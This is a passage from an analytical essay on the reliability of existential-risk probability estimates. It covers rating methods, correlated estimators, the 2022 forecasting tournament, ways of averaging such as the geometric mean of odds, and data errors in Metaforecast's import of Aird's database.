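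Beard and colleagues complained mainly that researchers keep citing poor studies when better ones exist. Rowe and Beard had already given one example, the 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, which relied only on the 2008 survey for its probability of unknown future risks.

The complaint applies more to some hazards than others. Someone who quotes Decker on supervolcanoes could instead quote a less pessimistic estimate based on the same kind of geological evidence. For AI, there was no such alternative in 2020, only better and worse surveys. The review calls one survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, an "honourable exception" to the general lack of care.

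Beard and colleagues attribute much of the bad practice to concern for reputation. Estimators who admit uncertainty may seem less credible, and explaining their reasoning makes their mistakes easier to find. If this is right, the most repeated estimates could be the ones with the fewest caveats. The review doesn't test this by comparing how often researchers cite each source, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

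### Baum's reply

In a reply later in 2020, summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum pointed out that the methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated poorly for accessibility. A rough calculation confirms this. If Very Low counts as 0 and High as 3, a method can score at most 9 across the three measures of quality. Methods with High accessibility average 1.8, those with Medium 4.3 and those with Low 5.8. Adapted models, the only method rated Very Low for accessibility, score 9. Weighted aggregation is an exception, since it is hard to use and still scores poorly.

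Better analysis therefore tends to take more resources, and Baum asks when it is worth the effort. He argues that numbers matter only when they affect a decision. An action that would reduce a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Officials often make important decisions without a probability, and many care less about the final number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it.

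This is more convincing for a government deciding whether to secure its laboratories than for most users of Aird's database. Those users are choosing between problems, so almost every action has a drawback. Working on pandemics, for example, leaves less time for nuclear war. The relative size of the risks therefore matters a great deal to them. Baum's point still affects how precise their numbers need to be. If one risk is 100 times larger than another, a crude method may be enough to show it, and a more precise estimate would not change the choice.

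In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argue that the field could easily improve both. This is consistent with Baum's trend, which concerns methods that researchers carry out well. An opinion given without training or explanation falls far short of what even an accessible method can achieve, and a few hours of calibration training and a paragraph of reasoning would improve it. Beard and colleagues also return to the value judgements hidden in terms like "existential catastrophe" and the importance of context in deciding which kinds of claim are appropriate.

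### How far can we trust the ratings?

Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal. Comparing it with Rowe and Beard's ratings from two years earlier gives some idea of how stable it is. The table below lists the 2018 rating and then the 2020 rating for each method that appears in both papers.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Simplicity, later accessibility | Ease of communication and use, later utility |
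|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | High, Low | Low, Low | High, High | Medium, Low |
| Individual opinion | Low, Low/Medium | High, Very Low | High, High | High, Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium, Medium | Low, Low | High, Medium | High, Low |
| Cooke's classical method | High, Low/Medium | High, Low | Medium, Low | Medium, Low |
| Delphi | High, High/Medium | High, Medium | Low, Low | High, Medium |
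| Prediction markets | Medium, Medium | Medium, Low | Medium, Medium | Medium, Low |

Of the 24 ratings, 16 changed, and 15 of those went down. Some of the changes come from differences in the rating system. The earlier scale had no Very Low, the criteria were worded differently, and the 2020 paper rates Cooke's method and Delphi as parts of larger families. In 2018 the uncertainty criterion was partly whether a method could produce useful results when little was known, which is always possible with an opinion. By 2020 it also included whether the method helped people overcome bias. That could explain why individual opinion fell from High to Very Low.

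The change in extrapolation's rating is harder to explain. In 2018 extrapolation was rated High for rigour and individual opinion Low, but two years later extrapolation was rated Low and individual opinion Low/Medium. The later ranking also conflicts with the hierarchy of evidence, which usually puts frequencies first and the opinion of a single expert near the bottom. The 2020 order makes sense for AI, which has no record to extrapolate from, while the 2018 order makes sense for asteroids and volcanoes. A single rating per method has to average over hazards with very different records, and Beard and colleagues conclude that a method's fit to the researcher's needs matters more than its overall performance.

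Some evaluators gave weighted aggregation higher ratings than those in the final table, but the chapter doesn't give their individual scores. The grades are thus a few people's pooled opinions, a type of evidence graded Low for handling uncertainty in the same table. They are still useful for large differences, such as the gap between adapted models and analytical arguments, on which different graders would probably agree. A difference of one level, such as Low against Medium, is no larger than these graders' disagreements with their own earlier work.

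Readers also can't use ratings of methods to tell which estimates are true, or even which are well made. Lipsitch and Fouchier used the same method and would get the same grades, although at least one of their answers is wrong by a factor of thousands. The 2008 survey and the survey by Grace and colleagues would also get the same grades as each other. An expert's unexplained guess could still be accurate.

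The ratings are still useful for judging a collection as a whole. Of the twelve entries for total risk in Aird's May 2020 copy, four use the doomsday argument, alone or as a starting point, six are the opinions of individuals or of 80,000 Hours, one is a survey, and one is the Metaculus forecast. None uses any of the three methods that the review rates highest, so a newcomer who reads all twelve sees a wide range of numbers but very little of the more careful work the reviewers asked for.

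### Later criticism

The Cambridge review came out again in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The new edition still says that no superforecasters have tried to predict human extinction. A forecasting tournament had already asked them to predict it, so the review's account of which methods people have tried is out of date.

Other critics have questioned the field's assumptions more than its choice of method. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) urged researchers to use recent developments in the risk assessment literature and to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction. They also criticised "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment", which treat dangers one at a time. The 2020 review also observes that catastrophes tend to combine several failures, but it sorts its evidence by hazard, as Aird's spreadsheet does. If Cremer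 and Kemp are right, a compilation could contain a good estimate for every hazard and still miss much of the danger, because it has no row for disasters with several causes.

They also argue that defining existential risk by the loss of future value ties the field to one group's values, and that better methods wouldn't fix this.

*What are the odds?* (2025) makes a narrower criticism, of one model of the risk from AI. The model treats protections as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that disaster happens only if every layer fails. If four independent layers each failed half the time, the risk would be 6.25%. The paper argues that the relationships between the layers make the probability higher than it first seems, and that two kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate. In decision theory, option uncertainty usually means not knowing what an action would lead to, and state-space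 uncertainty means not having a full list of the situations that could arise. State-space uncertainty is especially awkward for fault trees and Bayesian networks, because they leave out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of, and estimating the known routes more carefully won't add it.

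## Does agreement between the estimates mean anything?

Most readers can't check the evidence behind each estimate, so they may look for agreement instead. If Ord's estimate is 17% and the 2008 survey's is 19%, each figure seems to make the other more believable. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the people behind them could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

### Why an average can beat its members

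Suppose two people guess the weight of a suitcase that weighs 20 kg. One guesses 16 kg and the other 26 kg. They are wrong by 4 kg and 6 kg, but their average, 21 kg, is wrong by only 1 kg, because one guessed too low and the other too high. Now suppose the guesses are 24 kg and 26 kg. The errors are again 4 kg and 6 kg, but the average is 25 kg and is wrong by 5 kg. A simple identity covers both cases:

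squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses.

In the first case this is 26 − 25 = 1, and in the second it is 26 − 1 = 25. The average is never less accurate than its members typically are, but all of the improvement comes from the differences between them, so averaging identical answers adds nothing.

For larger groups, what matters is how closely people's errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells us nothing about anyone else's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. Suppose n people make estimates, each with an error of variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of the error in their average is then

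σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. The table gives this effective number for several numbers of estimates (n) and correlations (r). It includes n = 12 and n = 67 because Aird's database had 12 entries for total risk and 67 on its main sheet in May 2020.

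| Estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 67 | 67 | 8.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand estimates are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution, the version of the bell curve that covers several quantities at once. They found that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". A later paper in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls their result surprising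 in its full title.

The limit exists because each person's error has a private part, such as an arithmetic mistake, and a part common to the whole group, such as a false assumption that everyone makes. The correlation r is the common part's share of the total variance. Averaging twenty estimates cuts the variance of the private part to a twentieth but leaves the common part unchanged. Adding more entries to a compilation therefore can't remove a bias that the estimators share.

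Nobody knows r for estimates of existential risk, because measuring it would mean comparing people's errors, which requires knowing the true risk. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, which is clearly false of a database where one person supplies 18 entries. So we can't use it to calculate how many independent estimates the database is equivalent to. But treating the 67 entries as 67 separate opinions assumes r is zero, and the formula shows that even a modest correlation would remove most of the benefit of having so many.

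Dependence also makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. If each estimate's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the expected variance between the estimates is only σ²(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 1.4 times what the spread suggests, and at 0.8 it is 2.2 times. People often judge uncertainty by how far apart the estimates are, which makes them overconfident when the estimators influence each other.

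### How the estimators depend on one another

Aird warns on the front page of his database that the estimates are "unlikely to be very independent", because many estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked with each other a great deal. Someone who has read that the risk is 19% may move their own estimate towards that figure without noticing.

The field is small, and its members share employers and read the same work. Beard and colleagues name only four institutes when they describe who works in it. Six of the twelve entries for total risk in the May 2020 copy come from people or organisations with roots in Oxford. Two are Ord's, and the others are from Bostrom, MacAskill, 80,000 Hours (which MacAskill co-founded) and the 2008 survey, which Sandberg and Bostrom carried out at an Oxford conference. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which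 Bostrom directed.

Four more entries, by Leslie, Gott, Wells and Simpson, use the doomsday argument at least as a starting point, so a flaw in its basic idea would undermine all four. The remaining entries are from Rees and Metaculus, and the Metaculus forecasters could have read any of the others.

Estimates can also share data. Ord's 10% for AI risk has two factors, and one of them, a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI, is based partly on surveys of AI researchers. One survey of AI researchers also has its own entry in the database, so if the researchers misjudge how fast their field will move, the mistake affects both entries. Pamlin and Armstrong based their probability for unknown risks directly on the 2008 survey.

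Some estimators were responding to earlier work. Fodor wrote his estimates as a reply to Ord's *The Precipice*, and Sandberg made his estimate for nuclear war by changing Denkenberger's model. This can widen the spread of published estimates, because people are more likely to write a reply when they disagree. Fodor's estimate of AI risk is 200 times lower than Ord's, but we would probably not have Fodor's number if he had thought Ord was roughly right. The exchange is useful for its arguments, and it tells us little about how much informed people disagree in general.

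Finally, several people appear more than once. Armstrong has his own entries for AI and also co-wrote the Pamlin and Armstrong report. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote the paper on biosecurity and, with Ord, the one on natural extinction. The 2008 survey was anonymous, so we can't tell whether its participants also appear under their own names.

This problem may also affect the entries for different hazards. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that participants' predictions about risk were highly correlated across topics. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Ord could still be too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about pandemics, but if he is too pessimistic in general, many of his 18 entries are probably too high.

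### Who publishes a number

The formula for the effective number assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, which may not be true of a compilation. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird notes that estimators are typically people especially concerned about existential risk, so they are arguably "selected for" above-average pessimism.

An invented example shows how much selective publication can skew a compilation. Suppose 1,000 people have thought about the risk of extinction this century. A hundred of them put it at 10% and the other 900 put it at 0.1%. The worried people find the subject important, so half of them publish their estimates. The others mostly work on something else, and only one in a hundred publishes. There are now 50 published estimates of 10% and 9 of 0.1%. Even a compilation that recorded every published estimate correctly would have a median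 of 10%, which is 100 times the median of 0.1% among all 1,000 people.

This also limits Aird's plan to dilute the influence of Ord and the 2008 survey by adding more estimates. New estimates help if they come from people with a different reason for giving them, but those from other worried people mostly push readers in the same direction.

The selection could be innocent, since people may become worried because they have studied the subject and found that the danger is real. In that case, the people who publish would be better informed than those who don't. Both explanations would lead to a compilation with high estimates from people who have spent years on the subject. To tell them apart, we would need estimates on the same questions from capable people who did not choose to work on existential risk.

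### Do the estimates agree?

The total-risk estimates in Aird's database vary widely, from about 1% to 50%. Different time horizons explain only part of this range, because MacAskill's 1%, the survey's 19% and Rees's 50% all cover periods ending in or around 2100. These three estimates refer to different outcomes, but that doesn't explain the gap between MacAskill and the survey. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1%, while the respondents put the chance of extinction alone, which is one kind of existential catastrophe, at 19%.

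Among a dozen estimates between 1% and 50%, some pairs will be close by chance. Ord's 17% and the survey's 19% are one such pair, and they stand out because they are the two best-known estimates. Someone who quotes them as independent confirmation of each other leaves out the estimates from MacAskill and Metaculus.

The estimates for AI look more consistent. Ord and Christiano both gave 10%, and Rohin Shah and the 2008 survey both gave 5%. These four figures measure different things, but they are within a factor of two of each other, which is remarkable for a hazard with no historical record. They also come from members of the same small community. If the estimates agree because of the evidence, outsiders who study it should reach similar answers.

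### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, carried out a test of this kind, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that he and Tetlock planned it in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic and soon after Ord published his book. Many people were citing Ord's table, but it was one person's opinion. Karger also found a survey, presumably the 2008 one, in which people at a conference had "really quickly written down their forecasts". He knew of no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the main dangers together.

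The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting events within a year or two, such as the results of foreign elections. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks and other relevant subjects. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

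Participants worked in four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could revise their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to work together, and in the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. The first stage is especially useful for studying dependence because it records what people thought before other participants could influence them.

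FRI spent about six months on definitions, and its definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Differences between the participants' estimates therefore can't come from the mismatched outcomes and periods that make the compilations hard to interpret.

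Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until then, so FRI asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and paid those who came closest. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

The table gives the final median forecasts for 2100. In rows about a single hazard, the experts specialize in that hazard. The last row covers causes outside human control, such as asteroids.

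| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |

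The expert medians for single hazards come from small groups. Karger says that there were only about ten nuclear experts, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 29 experts for the question about extinction caused by AI. Still, the gap is large. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 13 times lower than Shah's 5% and 26 times lower than Ord's 10%, although Ord's figure covers more outcomes than extinction. The superforecasters also put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at only 0.01%, and Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from that cause is 330 times higher. (FRI left the pathogen question out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about it once in a survey afterwards.)

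### Months of debate

The two groups did not move closer together after hearing each other's reasons. According to FRI's announcement, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite cash incentives to persuade others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, concludes that after four months of discussion neither side had "materially moved the other's views".

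This lack of convergence would be puzzling, Karger and colleagues write, if the participants had been Bayesian agents, since two such people should move towards each other when they share their evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they would soon learn the answer. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts for AI would be. Worried people may therefore think their view is more widely shared than it is, and readers who learn about expert opinion from them would get the same impression.

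Some participants offered more ordinary reasons in the comments on FRI's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about a pandemic, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. That person's dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments could resolve such complicated disagreements and wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to persuade anyone when the two groups met.

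FRI tested the idea that people disagreed only because they hadn't engaged with each other. It brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views converged very little. FRI also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute. The best one it found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

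Karger thinks the most likely explanations are different expectations about the distant future and different general views of the world, such as how fragile society is and how well governments respond to danger. The correlation across hazards supports this. A belief that institutions usually fail could explain why someone gives high figures for both AI and nuclear war, whereas knowing a lot about AI can't explain the nuclear figure. Such a belief is also a good candidate for the part of the error that estimates in the compilations share, because most of the people who gave them may hold it, and evidence about a particular hazard would not correct it.

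### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This supports averaging in one respect, because it shows that errors on these short-run questions were not perfectly correlated and some of them cancelled out.

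But the two groups also made some of the same mistakes, such as expecting clean technology to develop faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The average of the two medians, $4.00, was closer to the actual cost than the experts' forecast but further from it than the superforecasters'. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

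Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. They had forecast results on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average across the four questions, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters shared a tendency to underestimate AI progress and were further off than the experts, so their low estimates of AI risk can't simply be treated as the neutral view of outsiders.

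FRI found that forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on any of the long-run risks. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. So short-run accuracy has so far given little reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 6% to one of 1%, or the reverse.

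People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at it put extinction from AI at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The five best experts put it at 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. This would matter if predicting others were a sign of good judgement in general, but Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know how their colleagues think, because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts.

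Statistical intervals don't correct for any of this. One reader of the announcement noticed that FRI's 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that the intervals describe what the median person in each group would forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. If FRI had recruited ten times as many similar superforecasters, the interval around 1% would have been even narrower, but any blind spot they share would have remained.

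### Could they agree because the evidence is good?

Agreement between estimates can be informative even when the estimates aren't independent. Astronomers agree about the risk from large asteroids largely because they use the same telescope surveys and the same physics. A mistake in the surveys would mislead all of them, but their agreement is still informative. Similarly, people who study existential risk might give similar numbers because they have read the same good arguments.

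How much agreement between estimates tells us depends on whether they rest on the same evidence. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considers how a decision maker should combine the opinions of experts who share information. Suppose two analysts both start by thinking a disaster is 1% likely, and after studying it both say 10%. Each must have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 11. If their evidence was independent, someone who trusts them both should multiply the original odds by 11 twice. This turns 1 to 99 into 121 to 99, a probability of about 55%. If they read the same report, the answer stays at 10%, however many others read it. The report may justify 10% if its evidence is good, but the analysts' agreement adds no further support.

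The tournament suggests which agreement comes from shared evidence. Experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates for extinction from non-human causes, for which there is a long physical record. Karger points out that this shows experts don't give higher figures for everything. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of seven or eight for nuclear war and AI, where there is no comparable record. If the experts' agreement about AI came from evidence as strong as the asteroid record, months of reading their arguments should have moved the superforecasters at least partway toward the experts' estimates.

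The superforecasters may have been stubborn. Karger and colleagues' explanation applies to both sides, and people with a reputation for accuracy may find it hard to accept an unfamiliar argument. One commenter noted that two forecasting groups with strong recent records, Samotsvety and Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster did, but admitted that the sample was small. The tournament therefore can't show that the experts are wrong, only that the arguments they share aren't strong enough to convince most capable people who hear them.

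The experts in the tournament were not fully separate from the earlier estimators. About 42% of them said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez that the experts' 6% for extinction was roughly in line with earlier academic work, but many of these experts belonged to the community that produced and circulated the earlier estimates, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than a compiler might assume. FRI warned that the experts who signed up couldn't be taken as representative of their fields. A commenter added that spending months arguing about the end of the world is a much more unusual choice for an expert than for someone who already enters forecasting tournaments, so the experts who agreed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

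Agreement between entries in the compilations is therefore most informative for natural hazards, where readers can check the shared evidence. For AI and engineered pandemics, it reflects the estimators' connections to one another more than the risk itself. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Two groups of careful people who used identical definitions still differed by a factor of six on the probability of extinction after months of discussion, so anyone who claims to know the risk more precisely needs evidence that neither group had.

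## What happens when the entries are averaged or copied into other tools?

A reader who finds a dozen estimates of the same danger will probably want a single number, and the easiest way to get one is to average them. An anonymous user did this in the May 2020 copy of Aird's spreadsheet, using the added columns that convert total-risk entries to a risk per century. The conversion worked for eight of the twelve entries.

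| Estimator | Estimate as entered | Years covered | Converted to a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 17% | 100 | 17.00% |
| 2008 survey | 19% | 92 | 20.47% |
| MacAskill | 1% | 80 | 1.25% |
| Leslie | 30% | 500 | 6.89% |
| Rees | 50% | 97 | 51.06% |
| Metaculus | 1% | 80 | 1.25% |
| Wells | 0.35% | 1 | 29.57% |
| Simpson | 0.2% | 1 | 18.14% |

A mean of 18.20% and a median of 17.57% appear below the rows. They are close to each other, to Ord's one in six, and to the 2008 survey, so it looks as if four methods gave the same answer.

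The mean and median don't independently confirm Ord's estimate or the survey's, because both are calculated from eight entries that include those two. The median is the average of the fourth and fifth entries, which are Ord's 17% and Simpson's 18.14%. Removing Ord changes little (the mean becomes 18.4% and the median 18.1%), but the median is then Simpson's entry, and it is unclear whether Simpson was estimating extinction. Rees's entry alone contributes 6.4 of the mean's 18.2 percentage points.

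The median is less stable than it looks. Removing any one entry leaves it between 17% and 18.1%, but removing two of the higher entries lowers it to somewhere in the wide gap between Leslie's 6.89% and Ord's 17%.

### The same entries under other rules

There are good reasons to remove some entries from the average. Rees was not estimating existential catastrophe, and Simpson may not have been. Wells gave a yearly probability as of 2009, and the copy extends it over a century with no sign that he expected it to stay constant. The table shows the averages after these and some other changes.

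| Entries used | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 18.2% | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| All eight, with Metaculus at 8% | 19.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% |
| Without Rees and Simpson | 12.7% | 11.9% | 7.4% |
| Without Rees, Simpson and Wells | 9.4% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Without Leslie and Metaculus | 22.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| All eight, with the copy's unused weights | 17.5% | 20.5% | 12.2% |

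Removing Rees, Simpson and Wells lowers every average because all three entries are above 17%. Someone who preferred a higher answer could argue for removing Leslie, whose 30% is a lower limit, and Metaculus, whose forecasters can't gain anything by being right about extinction. The geometric mean of odds for the remaining six is 16.7%, or one in six. That is a coincidence, but it shows how easily someone with a number in mind could find reasons to arrive at it.

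In the second row, the copy uses only the median of 1% for Metaculus, although Aird also recorded a mean of 8%. The copy's maker may not have noticed this choice. The mean is higher because a minority of forecasters gave much higher figures than the rest.

The copy also has a "subjective quality" column, with weights of 10 for the 2008 survey, 3 for Metaculus and 1 for each of the other entries in the averages. The averages don't use these weights. If they did, the weighted median would be the survey's own 20.5%, because the survey would have 10/19 of the total weight. It is strange to trust a quick poll of about 13 people ten times as much as a book that reviews the evidence hazard by hazard. The slides *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* list giving poor sources equal weight as a common mistake, but unequal weights only help if the person who chooses them knows which sources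 are poor.

Even the order of averaging and converting between yearly and century risk changes the result. The copy has a column for each, and both hold the same estimates. The mean of the yearly column is 0.22%, which comes to about 20% over a century, while the mean of the century column is 18.2%.

### Which average is right?

The slides also list "only arithmetic means of probabilities" among the common problems. The usual alternative is the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converts the result back to a probability. For estimates of 1% and 50%, the odds are 1/99 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.1005, which gives a pooled probability of 9.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 25.5%.

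Taking the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities avoids an inconsistency. The geometric mean of the two probabilities of extinction, 1% and 50%, is 7.1%, and the geometric mean of the matching probabilities of survival, 99% and 50%, is 70.4%. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to only about 77%. With odds, pooling the chance of extinction gives the same result as pooling the chance of survival.

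A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving AI Risk* considers the geometric mean of odds a good default for pooling forecasts by "epistemic peers", meaning people with similar knowledge and ability. The commenter adds that the rule has a number of exceptions and that others, Ord in particular, had objected to it.

If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the laws of probability require you to put the risk at 25.5%, not at the 9.1% given by the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean therefore suits people who are choosing between rival accounts of the world, one of which is correct, while the geometric mean of odds suits people who are all reading the same evidence and make errors in both directions.

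Neither description fits the eight entries well. The estimators disagree about more than how to read shared evidence, so they aren't peers in the commenter's sense. But treating the entries as rival accounts, each with a one in eight chance of being right, would require a reason to think Simpson's account is exactly as likely to be right as Ord's, and the copy provides none. The geometric mean of odds seems the fairer summary of the views in these eight sources, and the arithmetic mean seems the better guide for someone who wants to be prepared in case the pessimists are right. The choice moves the average from 11% to 18%, so anyone who publishes an average should name the method.

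The methods differ most when estimates spread over several orders of magnitude, as estimates of existential risk usually do. The arithmetic mean then depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. If MacAskill had said one in a million instead of 1%, his estimate would be 10,000 times lower, but the mean of the eight would fall only from 18.2% to 18.0%. Very low estimates can dominate the geometric mean of odds. Adding a ninth person who says one in a million lowers it from 11.1% to 3.3%, and a single person who says zero would make it zero. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, but it is sensitive to how many optimists and pessimists the compiler happened to find.

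Estimates for engineered pandemics show this more clearly than those for total risk. Excluding the one for pathogen research, the earlier table has five estimates, ranging from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.0001% to the 2008 survey's 2% and Ord's 3.3%. Their mean is 1.06%, which is 56 times the median of 0.019%. The geometric mean of odds is also 0.019%. The mean is little more than the sum of Ord's and the survey's estimates divided by five, but reporting only the median would hide that these two sources put the risk at 2% or more.

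In such a skewed set, the mean is normally far above the median because a few high estimates pull it up. The eight estimates in the annualised copy run from 1.25% to 51%, and only three are within five points of the mean. But the mean and median are close in that copy, which tends to make people conclude that the estimates are evenly balanced around a centre. The slides suggest showing several measures of the centre and of the spread. For these eight entries, readers would have learned more from the range than from either average.

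No method of averaging can fix a mismatch between the things averaged. Only two entries give a chance of existential catastrophe for roughly this century, Ord's 17% and MacAskill's 1.25%, and their mean of 9.1% would misrepresent both men's views. *Forecasting Thread*, an online discussion to which Aird contributed, dealt with the mismatch in advance by asking each participant for a probability distribution over when the same outcome, an existential catastrophe, might happen. The aim was to produce "comparable, standardized" predictions. The answers would still reflect the participants' biases, but nobody would have to guess what an entry referred to before averaging it.

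### Turning a spreadsheet into forecasts

People who average a table by hand can see its notes, but a program usually reads only the number. QURI, a research group that makes forecasting tools, built *Metaforecast*, a search engine for probabilities from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its developers also imported Aird's database, under the platform name "X-risk estimates". They turned each entry into a yes-or-no question and gave each answer one probability between 0 and 1.

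Much of the import's history is public, because programmers save each revision of their files as a "commit". On 16 March 2021, NunoSempere tidied the layout of the descriptions that accompany the numbers (*Daily commit*, 2021). Several of the numbers in the file were wrong at the time, and the table compares some of them with what Aird had recorded.

| Estimate | Aird's text | Stored for "Yes" | As a percentage |
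|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, AI | About 10% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Garfinkel, AI | About 0.1–1% | 0.055 | 5.5% |
| Tallinn, existential catastrophe this century | 33–50% | 41.5 | 4,150% |
| Metaculus, extinction by 2100 | Median 1%, mean 8% | 0.08 | 8% |
| Leslie, extinction in five centuries | At or above 30% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, pandemics, yearly | 0.0000016–0.008% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |

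The errors for Christiano and Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, look like misplaced decimal points. Ten per cent is 0.1, and the midpoint of Garfinkel's range is 0.0055. The import made Christiano's estimate too low and Garfinkel's too high, which reversed their order. Christiano's actual figure is 10 to 100 times Garfinkel's, but in the import Garfinkel's was five and a half times Christiano's.

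For Tallinn, somebody took the midpoint of 33 and 50, which is 41.5, and forgot to divide by 100. The file therefore gave "No" a probability of −40.5. A program probably calculated this by subtracting "Yes" from 1, since other entries contain values like 0.6699999999999999, which computers produce when they subtract decimals. No check stopped the negative probability from entering the file.

NunoSempere (2021), in *Fixed typos*, corrected Tallinn's numbers to 0.415 and 0.585 at 12:29 the same day. The next revision deleted Christiano's entry instead of replacing 0.01 with 0.1. Deleting it may have been better, because Christiano had estimated a loss of expected value, which no event could settle as a Yes or a No. Neither revision changed Garfinkel's 0.055, which is more than five times the top of his range.

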